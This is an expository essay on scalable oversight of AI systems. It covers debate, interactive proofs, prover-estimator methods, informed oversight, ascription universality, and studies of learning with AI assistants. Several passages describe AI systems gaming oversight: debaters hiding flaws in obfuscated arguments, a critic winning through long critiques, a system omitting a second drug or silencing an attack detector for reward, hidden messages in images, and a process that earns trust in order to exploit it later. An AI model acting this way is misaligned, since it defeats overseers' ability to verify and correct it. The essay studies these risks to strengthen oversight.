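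Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets someone verify that the answer is right, from an explanation of how the model reached it. They add that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding. Their experiment measured only whether the contractors could tell right solutions from wrong ones. An overseer could check the arithmetic behind the 80 mg well within 45 seconds without knowing what the 0.2 stands for, and the solution would still count as legible.

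The method needs the correct answer to every training problem, so it does not cover the questions amplification is meant to answer. Without those answers, a model can learn to exploit a weak judge, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, though training through debate reduced the problem there. Kirchner and colleagues also suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. This could avoid the legibility tax and would reduce the pressure on a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning. But the readable solution may not match how the first model found its answer.

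### Learning with an AI assistant

Education researchers have tested more directly what people can do on their own after getting help from AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints largely prevented this loss, but its users did no better than the pupils who had practised without AI.

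In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on adults who already had relevant skills. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a library for programs that juggle several tasks at once. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, one group had an assistant based on GPT-4o and the other had documentation and web search. Both groups had to build two features as quickly as possible and then take a quiz. The engineers with the assistant scored around 50% and the others around 65%. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, which was not a significant difference. Shen and Tamkin found losses in conceptual understanding, reading code and debugging, all skills people need to supervise an AI that writes code.

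Other experiments have had mixed results:

- *Programming students, 2026.* *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Those with help finished in 16 minutes on average and the others in 24, but the students without help did better on a quiz about the content, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48% of the AI group. Remembering a line is not the same as understanding it, but it is hard to explain code one can't remember.
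- *Logic puzzles, 2026.* In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could ask for AI help only in the middle of three phases. Those who had asked for it later solved 3.42 items a minute without help, and those who had not solved 3.86. The researchers randomised how much the help cost, but the participants chose whether to use it, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.
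- *Beginners with a code generator, 2023.* In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), learners who had practised with Codex, an early OpenAI system, did about as well the next day as learners who had not. They scored 61% on writing code without help, against 63%.
- *Essays, 2025.* A review of such trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), describes one by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants. ChatGPT improved their essays, but they gained no more knowledge than the others and checked their own progress less.
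- *Unaided tests, 2026.* The same review reports that in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance and then lowered performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

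### When the help taught people something

How people used the help explains some of this variation. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Liu and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in their screen recordings. According to Anthropic's summary of their experiment, the engineers who learned most used the assistant to build their understanding while they worked, by asking follow-up questions, requesting explanations, or asking about concepts and writing the code themselves.

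This evidence is weaker than it looks because the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask for explanations may be more motivated or already know more, and might have learned more with any tool. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who got hints and who got answers. It supports the claim that giving people answers harms learning, but it does not show that hints teach more than ordinary practice.

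The difference fits what Hills would expect. Pupils who receive the answer skip drawing the conclusion from the reasons, which is one of the abilities she lists, while pupils who receive a hint still have to do it. The grandmasters also had to try each position before they saw AlphaZero's line. An explanation that includes its conclusion makes it easy to skip this work, even if it gives every reason. An overseer could avoid that by working out the dose from the 80% and the 25% before looking at the tree's answer, or by predicting the dose for a patient with better kidneys.

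Learning this way takes time, and the overseer may have thousands of answers to approve. The student programmers without AI took about 50% longer on their tasks than those who had it. Learning also takes several examples of the same kind. A hospital overseer who sees many doses for patients with weak kidneys can practise on them, but an overseer who asks a tree to design a city's transit system may never see a second case to test their understanding of the first.

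## The argument that checking is enough

An overseer who approves thousands of answers, or who will never see a second transit system, has little chance to learn the reasons behind each one. On one view they don't need to:

1. An overseer's task is to accept true answers and reject false ones.
2. A checker with limited time and knowledge can do this without following all the reasoning behind an answer.
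3. Amplification and debate approximate such checkers.
4. So an overseer does not need to understand the answers they approve.

A check tests the answer at hand, whereas a good track record supports an answer because similar answers were right. Computer scientists have proved precise versions of the second premise. The third premise is about real people and AI systems, and the evidence for it is mixed.

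### Random checks

Suppose an AI system has multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and an overseer wants to know whether its answer, C, is right. Redoing the work the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check. The overseer writes down a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, works out A(Br) and Cr, and compares them, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is right, the two results always match.

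If C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr match at most half the time. Suppose column 7 of C contains a mistake. If two lists differ only in the seventh place, the gap between A(Br) and Cr is different for each, so it cannot be zero for both. All possible lists fall into pairs like this, and at most one list in each pair gives a match.

The overseer can repeat the check with a fresh random list each time. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 checks is at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and all 20 take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The overseer doesn't learn how the system found the product or, when a check fails, where the mistake is.

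Freivalds's check needs only one message from the system. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a more general arrangement, the interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier by answering questions the prover cannot predict. Like Kirchner and colleagues' game, an interactive proof must meet the conditions of completeness and soundness, but each may fail with a very small probability. Soundness, the rejection of false claims, holds even against a prover far more capable than the verifier, so the idea appeals to people who want to supervise AI systems.

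Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that such a verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is working out who wins a suitable board game from a given position if both sides play perfectly. But the verifier's questions depend on the details of an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and no such definition exists for what makes a transit system good.

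### The colour-blind friend

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also asked how much a verifier must learn to be convinced. A well-known illustration involves a colour-blind friend and two balls, identical except that one is red and the other green. The friend suspects they are the same colour. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours then tells him whether he swapped them.

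If the balls were the same colour, this person could only guess and would be right half the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, the friend can be practically certain that the balls differ, since a guesser would manage this about once in a million attempts. He still doesn't know which ball is red. He also can't use the experience to convince anyone else, because someone watching a recording could suspect that the two had agreed on the swaps in advance.

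Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, this means the verifier could have produced a record of the conversation without the other person. The friend could have done this because he knows when he swapped the balls, so if he assumes that the claim is true, he can fill in the other person's answers.

By definition, a proof can convince someone completely without giving them any understanding of why the claim is true. If somebody repainted one of the balls, the friend could not tell whether the two still differed in colour. But he does understand why the test would catch someone who was guessing, and without that the 20 answers would mean little to him.

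### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have faced the same situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them, which no person could have done by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, later wrote that they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and mostly didn't doubt that it was.

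In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the four-colour theorem by writing out the whole proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Readers then need only trust the small part of the program that checks the steps and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Proof assistants can also check proofs that experts cannot fully verify. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the densest way to stack balls and reported that they were 99% certain of it. In 2014 a team led by Hales finished a version that a computer had checked in full.

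AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the published results took about three hours of computing each. Many of the proofs, but not all, come with versions written for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that it soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. Mathematicians on an independent panel that OpenAI consulted have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of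 Breakthroughs*.

When a theorem has a Lean proof, mathematicians can use it in their own work without trusting the model that found the proof, because even a dishonest system's proof passes only if it is valid. But they may not get a reason they can follow. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He could not make sense of the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

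Other mathematicians objected to the whole enterprise. Before the release, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter. It warned that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that after the release a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged a return to science centred on human understanding, in a statement that Terence Tao shared.

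These complaints dispute whether telling true from false is the whole task, because the mathematicians want something besides true theorems. The complaints do not count against the claim that a limited checker can separate true answers from false ones, which Lean does for theorems better than any person.

### One branch of a large argument

Most questions that overseers face have no formal statement that a program could check. Debate is meant to make the answers to those questions checkable by having a capable opponent look for weak points.

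*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a human might check a large set of changes to a computer program. One AI system writes the changes and another reviews them. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a shared library, and says the library doesn't behave as the writer assumes. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. The human judge only has to look up the version number, without having read most of the code.

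The amount of checking a judge avoids grows quickly with the size of the argument. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, it has a million claims at the bottom level, and the judge looks at one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript to reach the right verdict.

If the reviewer wins, the judge has seen a specific fault and can say why the program fails. If the author wins, the judge knows only that a strong opponent attacked the code where it looked weakest and failed. The judge can then approve the code but can't say what would happen if someone changed another part of it. But in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a debate researcher hopes that each answer people rely on will trace back to a setting in which the human "fully understood why that answer is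 correct". The code example meets that hope for the library version but not for the program.

### How well judges do

In the first experiments on short debates, in 2022, the debates did not improve judges' accuracy. Later experiments had more success by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University asked judges questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two experts who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

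In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the experts with language models. Human judges got 88% of answers right after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker language models acting as judges got 76% and 48%. Later that year, a team led by Zachary Kenton extended the test to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. In that setting, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier gains came from bringing hidden evidence to the judge rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

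Two later studies included people who began with a false belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after hearing from a single adviser. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on topics most of the public knows little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after hearing from a single adviser.

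That is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above guessing between two answers. A single run of Freivalds's check also gives the overseer little evidence, but repeated runs give strong evidence. If 101 judges were each right 57.6% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. But runs of Freivalds's check are independent because the overseer chooses the random numbers, whereas people who read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake. The best group method that Carro and colleagues tried, a weighted vote, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

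Debate has had mixed results with weaker AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of one such judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, and lowered that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may have been due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found a possible explanation for such differences when they tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped three of the pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers, and made no difference to the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to test. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the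 argument's logic, since a judge who takes the critic's word is deferring to a second AI system instead of checking the first.

Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn which arguments persuade it. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a debate between a solver and a critic kept the weak judge accurate for much longer than training the solver alone. The share of right answers peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win nearly every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself.

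A wrong verdict during training can also cause more than one mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that, for some problems, a model that could learn from a perfect judge with only *d* mistakes will make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k* if the judge is wrong *k* times. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

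### Arguments too tangled to refute

Everything so far assumes that the opponent can find the weak point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption often fails. They had run debates between people, including some in which debaters who knew physics argued physics problems to judges who did not. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix, and thought that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

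Prime numbers give a clear example. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this into ten smaller claims, that it has no factor in the first tenth of the range below it, none in the second tenth, and so on. The honest debater knows from the fast test that at least one of these claims is false, but doesn't know which. Whichever claim it challenges, the dishonest debater splits that one into ten more. The debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factors, and the dishonest debater will appear to the judge to be right.

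The judge cannot solve this by siding with an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere, because an opponent could say that about any long, correct argument. A decomposition tree has the same problem. Each helper could find nothing wrong with its own piece, and the overseer at the root would accept a false conclusion.

If debaters had to give the complete argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge, a dishonest debater could not hide the flaw. For a program, this would mean documenting in detail how every part works and why. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate along these lines in 2024. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why giving the complete argument is often impossible. An argument short enough for an AI system to check may become too long for even that system to write down when it is broken into steps that a person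 can judge. Debaters can then explore only a small part of it, which lets a dishonest debater hide the flaw.

### Putting odds on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this with a different game. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the prover's reward increases with the size of the error it exposes.

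Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator's figure is off by only one percentage point and the prover gets very little reward. If the prover uses the same trick at the next level, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point, so the prover has little reason to make tangled arguments.

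The same arithmetic can defeat an honest prover. Suppose that a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, and they are. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, without knowing which, and again give each a 99% chance of being true. The conclusion is then false on the estimator's account, although each of its probabilities is off by only one percentage point. So the method accepts true answers only if they are stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

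Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority would be overturned only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, were wrong. The estimator would therefore have to give the favourable studies an average chance of error of at least 25%, and the prover could expose doubts that large. The claim about the 80 mg dose is also fairly stable, since it rests on only three subclaims. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps is unstable because one bad step makes the whole proof invalid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

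Their guarantee has other conditions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, at least for nearly all questions.
- The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one.
- The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so an argument has to proceed in steps with few branches.
- Training has to reach a state in which the prover has settled on a strategy and the estimator has found a good reply to it.

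Proofs about debate can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers, who then became co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) drops two of these conditions. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too delicate. For example, a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion is too delicate because a single bad paper would reverse the result. Otherwise, the opponent picks one supporting paper at random. If the debater says that two-thirds of the papers support a conclusion that is false, then at least a quarter of the papers cited as support do not support it, so the opponent picks a false subclaim at least one time in four.

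With three levels of this kind, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, while checking every leaf would take more than 970,000 judgments. This guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no other debate method can do substantially better unless it uses more about human judgment than the answers people give. Shamir proved a stronger result by using the exact definition of the problem, but researchers could do the same here only if they could "read the code" of human judgment.

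This method requires the opponent to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims well enough to see which ones matter most. It doesn't have to know which ones are false. That understanding is close to what Grimm means by grasping dependence, but the opponent is an AI system. The judge only answers the question at the end of the branch, and the theory assumes that the judge answers it correctly.

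### When a person does the checking

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that last assumption. They consider a person reviewing one claim from a language model, without a second model to oppose it. The person asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. The person rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. They call the aim "verifiability without transparency", because the person never needs to see inside the model or find out how it reached its answer.

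Each kind of mistake has a proven bound. The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model says, as long as the person knows how often a check could let a false claim through and how often people carry out the check badly. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

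The second bound can be low. Suppose that a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and that the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks. A false claim then passes 20 checks less than twice in a million attempts, almost as rarely as before. But a true claim passes all 20 with a probability of only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With mistakes on 5% of checks, that falls to 36%. More checks make the overseer less likely to accept a false answer but more likely to reject a true one. Zhang and colleagues add that a person with a fixed amount of attention has less for each check when there are more of them, although smaller checks may be easier to do well.

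The bound for false claims depends on having a good check. One of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's requirements, chosen at random, against the records, they will find a single conflict only if they picked the right requirement. With 200 requirements and one conflict, an organiser who checks 20 will miss it 90% of the time. Freivalds's check does better because a mistake anywhere in the product affects the result half the time. Someone has to design a check with that property, and many claims may not allow one.

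Zhang and colleagues simulated the procedure on very hard science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model in the person's place. For some pairs of models, the answers that the second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were no better. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how often human reviewers make mistakes.

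### If the overseer's task ends with a verdict

If an overseer's task is only to accept true answers and reject false ones, the argument succeeds wherever an exact check exists. An overseer who has a Lean proof, or who has run Freivalds's check 20 times, would gain almost no accuracy by understanding why the answer is right. They still need to know what the claim means and why passing the check is evidence for it, as the colour-blind friend did. They can take the second on trust from someone who knows the mathematics, but somebody has to make sure that the formal claim matches the question people asked.

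For answers that rest on a great deal of evidence, such as whether a drug works, the conclusion depends on three conditions: the evidence is stable, the debaters are well trained, and people judge the final small question correctly. Existing experiments haven't shown that all three can be met together. They tested judges on short exchanges, where people still made many mistakes, rather than on the tiny, easily checked claims that the theory relies on, which come at the end of a long branch of debate. Better experiments could settle whether the conditions can be met without showing that judges understand anything more.

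The argument applies least to questions like how to design a transit system, where nobody has defined a correct answer to check against. It also leaves open whether a true answer is all an overseer needs. A system might correctly report that an 80 mg dose follows from the patient's records and the drug's data sheet, and pass every check on that claim, but leave out information it has about a second drug the patient has started taking.

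## The argument that the overseer must know what the system knows

Suppose the system knows about the second drug but leaves it out of its report, and that drug halves the speed at which the patient's other organs remove the first one. The right dose is then 60 mg. Every step behind the system's answer of 80 mg can pass every check, and the patient still gets a third too much.

Paul Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the task of preventing this. The overseer must know everything the system knows that is relevant to whether the system's action is good. Besides checking that an answer is true, the overseer therefore has to find out what the answer omits.

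### Rewards from an overseer who knows less

A system trained on an overseer's ratings learns to do whatever the overseer rates highly. In Christiano's example, the system has to paint an original picture, and the overseer can't tell whether the result copies some obscure work. If the system looked through a gallery of pictures while working, the overseer can check which ones it saw. But the system may have absorbed the obscure work during training, and then a copy earns the same rating as an original.

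In a later example with higher stakes, a system defends a computer network, and the overseer rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The system can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Monitoring all network traffic helps little, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do great damage.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) explains that an overseer can have the same problem even when it is more intelligent than the system it oversees. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A, which produces an output y. The output is worth U(y), and A's reward is B(y), B's estimate of that worth. If A can't foresee any error in the estimate, its best way to raise B(y) is to raise U(y). But while choosing y, A may have thoughts that B doesn't have, and then A can foresee errors. Suppose B wants pictures of cats with no secret messages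 hidden in the pixels, but can't detect such messages. B must then give a cat picture the same score with or without a message, so A has no reason to leave messages out.

Another of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function, which scrambles a string of digits in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If B wants a scrambled string whose original began with 111, A can hand over the original, and B can scramble it to check. If B wants a string that did *not* come from such an original, A has nothing to hand over as proof, even if it complied. A could choose its string by a provably random method, but that solution doesn't extend to most other tasks. The system with the patient's records has a similar difficulty, since no short piece of evidence shows that it left nothing out.

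Freivalds's check avoids these problems because whether a product of two tables is correct depends only on the tables, not on how the system found the product or what else it knows.

### Why the overseer can't just say no

In online comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer can't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they don't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A system that may take only actions its overseer understands will never take those, and it will lose to rivals without that rule. Amplification might eventually let the overseer understand them, but by then more capable systems would have found others the overseer didn't understand. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences the overseer foresees and others they don't.

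Dai then suggested that the system explain each action. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is *bad*, which calls for something like debate. He added that some of what a model knows comes from complicated patterns in its training data, which a hint may not convey.

The system may also get a lower reward if it explains its action. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a reward equal to the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for an informative explanation, and points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose every available treatment has a drawback that only the system knows about. If it explains the drawback, it gets a rating of 5 and a bonus of 2, for a total of 7. If it says nothing, it gets a rating of 9 and no bonus. A bonus above 4 would make explaining the better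 choice, but nobody knows in advance how large the bonus has to be.

Dai next proposed that overseers ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve actions with bad effects they hadn't foreseen, but people deciding alone make the same mistake. Christiano answered that people who reach a sophisticated decision themselves understand why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. A pharmacist who chooses a dose with the second drug in mind already knows about that drug when judging the dose. A person rating a trained system's choices may lack the knowledge the system used to make them.

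Christiano acknowledged that people also do things because similar things have worked before. Dai pointed out that such people don't always understand why their decisions work either. Someone with a faulty attack detector might unknowingly keep doing whatever silences it. So deciding and rating differ only in degree, but the difference matters because training tries far more actions than a person would, so it is more likely to find the ones that silence the detector.

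### Trusting the tree whatever one learns

Amplification is supposed to solve this problem by making the overseer better informed than the system. To do this, it would have to meet a standard Christiano calls ascription universality. A question-answering system, such as a decomposition tree, meets this standard if it is better informed than any computation up to a given size, including the AI system it oversees.

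Comparing the tree with the AI system requires a way to say what each believes. For the tree, Christiano uses its answers to questions. The AI system might hide what it knows, so he allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. One could ask it questions, or infer what a chess program believes about a position from its moves, assuming it is trying to win. But the method must not do the hard reasoning itself. For example, a program that always answers "yes" does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it answers "yes" when asked whether the theorem is true.

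Write Eₜ for the tree's expectations and Eₛ for the AI system's. E stands for the expectations of a third party, the person deciding whether to trust the tree. The tree's expectations dominate the system's, from this person's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(Eₜ, Eₛ)] = E[Eₜ[X] | Φ(Eₜ, Eₛ)]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. A suitable fact is roughly one that concerns only finitely many expectations, a restriction meant to avoid self-referential paradoxes. The tree is universal if it dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to every computation up to the given size.

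Let X be the right dose for the patient, and suppose the person learns that the tree expects 80 mg and the system expects 60 mg. For the tree to dominate the system, the person must then expect 80 mg too. If they would suspect that the system had noticed something the tree missed and move to 65 mg, the tree doesn't dominate the system. The tree would if it too knew about the second drug, or if it had a good reason to dismiss the system's 60 mg.

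Christiano didn't require the tree to be more accurate about every quantity, since no tree could meet that requirement. Learning a true fact sometimes moves an expectation away from the truth, and a bad program can be right by luck. He admitted that his definition was preliminary and that its dependence on a point of view was probably a flaw.

The condition also applies to the person's own beliefs. Once they learn that the tree expects 80 mg, they must expect 80 mg too, whatever they thought before. Zagzebski's view that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons has the same result. But a universal tree already knows everything the person knows, so they lose nothing by setting their own reasons aside.

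If the tree is universal, a short argument shows that its rewards are sound:

1. The tree rewards each action with its own expectation of how good the action is.
2. The system picks the action with the higher reward, so the tree expects that action to be better.
3. We trust the tree's expectations over the system's and over our own.
4. So we too should expect the system to have picked the better action.

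The second step can fail once training ends and the system meets new situations. Christiano's extreme example is a system that behaves well until someone factors a certain enormous number. Until then, the system may not be planning to misbehave, so an overseer who knows everything it currently "knows" will find nothing wrong. He treats this as a separate problem, which calls for searching during training for situations that would make the system misbehave.

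No fixed tree can be universal, because there will always be larger computations, so Christiano lets the tree's resources grow with the size of the system. In practice, the tree may also need to inspect the system's internal calculations and training data. According to *nuances with ascription universality*, a good definition should also count the beliefs of any systems that helped create the one in question. A training process might search for ways to deceive the overseer and store the results in the finished model as something like a lookup table, which would have no beliefs of its own.

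### Ramanujan's intuitions

Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could meet this standard if the system reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, and others have since proved almost all of them. He often couldn't say where they came from, and credited a family goddess. Once a friend read him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan at once gave a continued fraction, a type of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, that he then asked himself which one, and that the answer came to him.

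Such an answer is easy to check. With 288 houses and x = 204, the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. A mathematician can also work out afterwards why the answer is correct. If n is the number of houses, setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as (2n + 1)² = 2(2x)² + 1. So (2n + 1)/(2x) must be extremely close to the square root of 2, and the continued fraction for that root gives the candidates 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204.

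Zhu accepted that helpers who break reasoning into explicit steps could verify Ramanujan's results. But he doubted that they could reproduce the intuitions behind those results, because as far as he knew no later mathematician had reasoned in the same style. He assumed, perhaps wrongly, that HCH would have to reproduce such intuitions to be universal.

Christiano's view is more permissive. A universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works", and can ask one helper in its tree whether the intuition has been right in the past. The tree has further obligations only when the intuition also implies facts that nobody can confirm from that track record. Suppose people check many of Ramanujan's claims against proofs and come to trust him, and he then gets claims from the same visions that nobody can prove. The tree can still reason that his visions produce truths in general, if that hypothesis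 was more plausible to begin with than "his visions produce truths only in the cases I can check".

### Fifty passed checks

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that proviso. An overseer considers three hypotheses about a process that produces claims, and the process then passes 50 independent checks in a row.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of passing all 50 | Probability after |
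|---|---|---|---|
| True everywhere | 0.70 | 1 | 0.874 |
| True only where someone can check | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, anywhere | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

A process that is wrong 10% of the time passes 50 checks with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of passing gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.001, and dividing each by their total gives the last column.

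The checks have almost ruled out the careless process. But "true everywhere" is still seven times as probable as "true only where someone can check", just as it was before the checks. Another 5,000 checks wouldn't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict that every check will succeed. As with any sampling bound, the results apply only to the kind of case the overseer sampled.

Dai worried that the probability of "true only where I can check" could stay close to 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. The numbers above give 12.5%, which is still high enough to support Dai's point. If an answer depends on ten independent processes of this kind, the chance that all ten are true everywhere is about 26%.

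Christiano's other reply was that a process that is right only where people check it is probably not catastrophic unless it is also steering towards a bad outcome. If Ramanujan's visions failed outside the range of proof, mathematicians would end up with some false theorems. A process that produces true claims to earn trust, in order to exploit it later, would choose its false claims to do damage. Such a process also changes the starting probabilities, because "true only where someone can check" is a strange hypothesis about a mathematician's visions but is what one would expect from a process trying to gain trust. If the overseer gave this hypothesis and "true everywhere" the same starting probability, they would end up at about 50% each.

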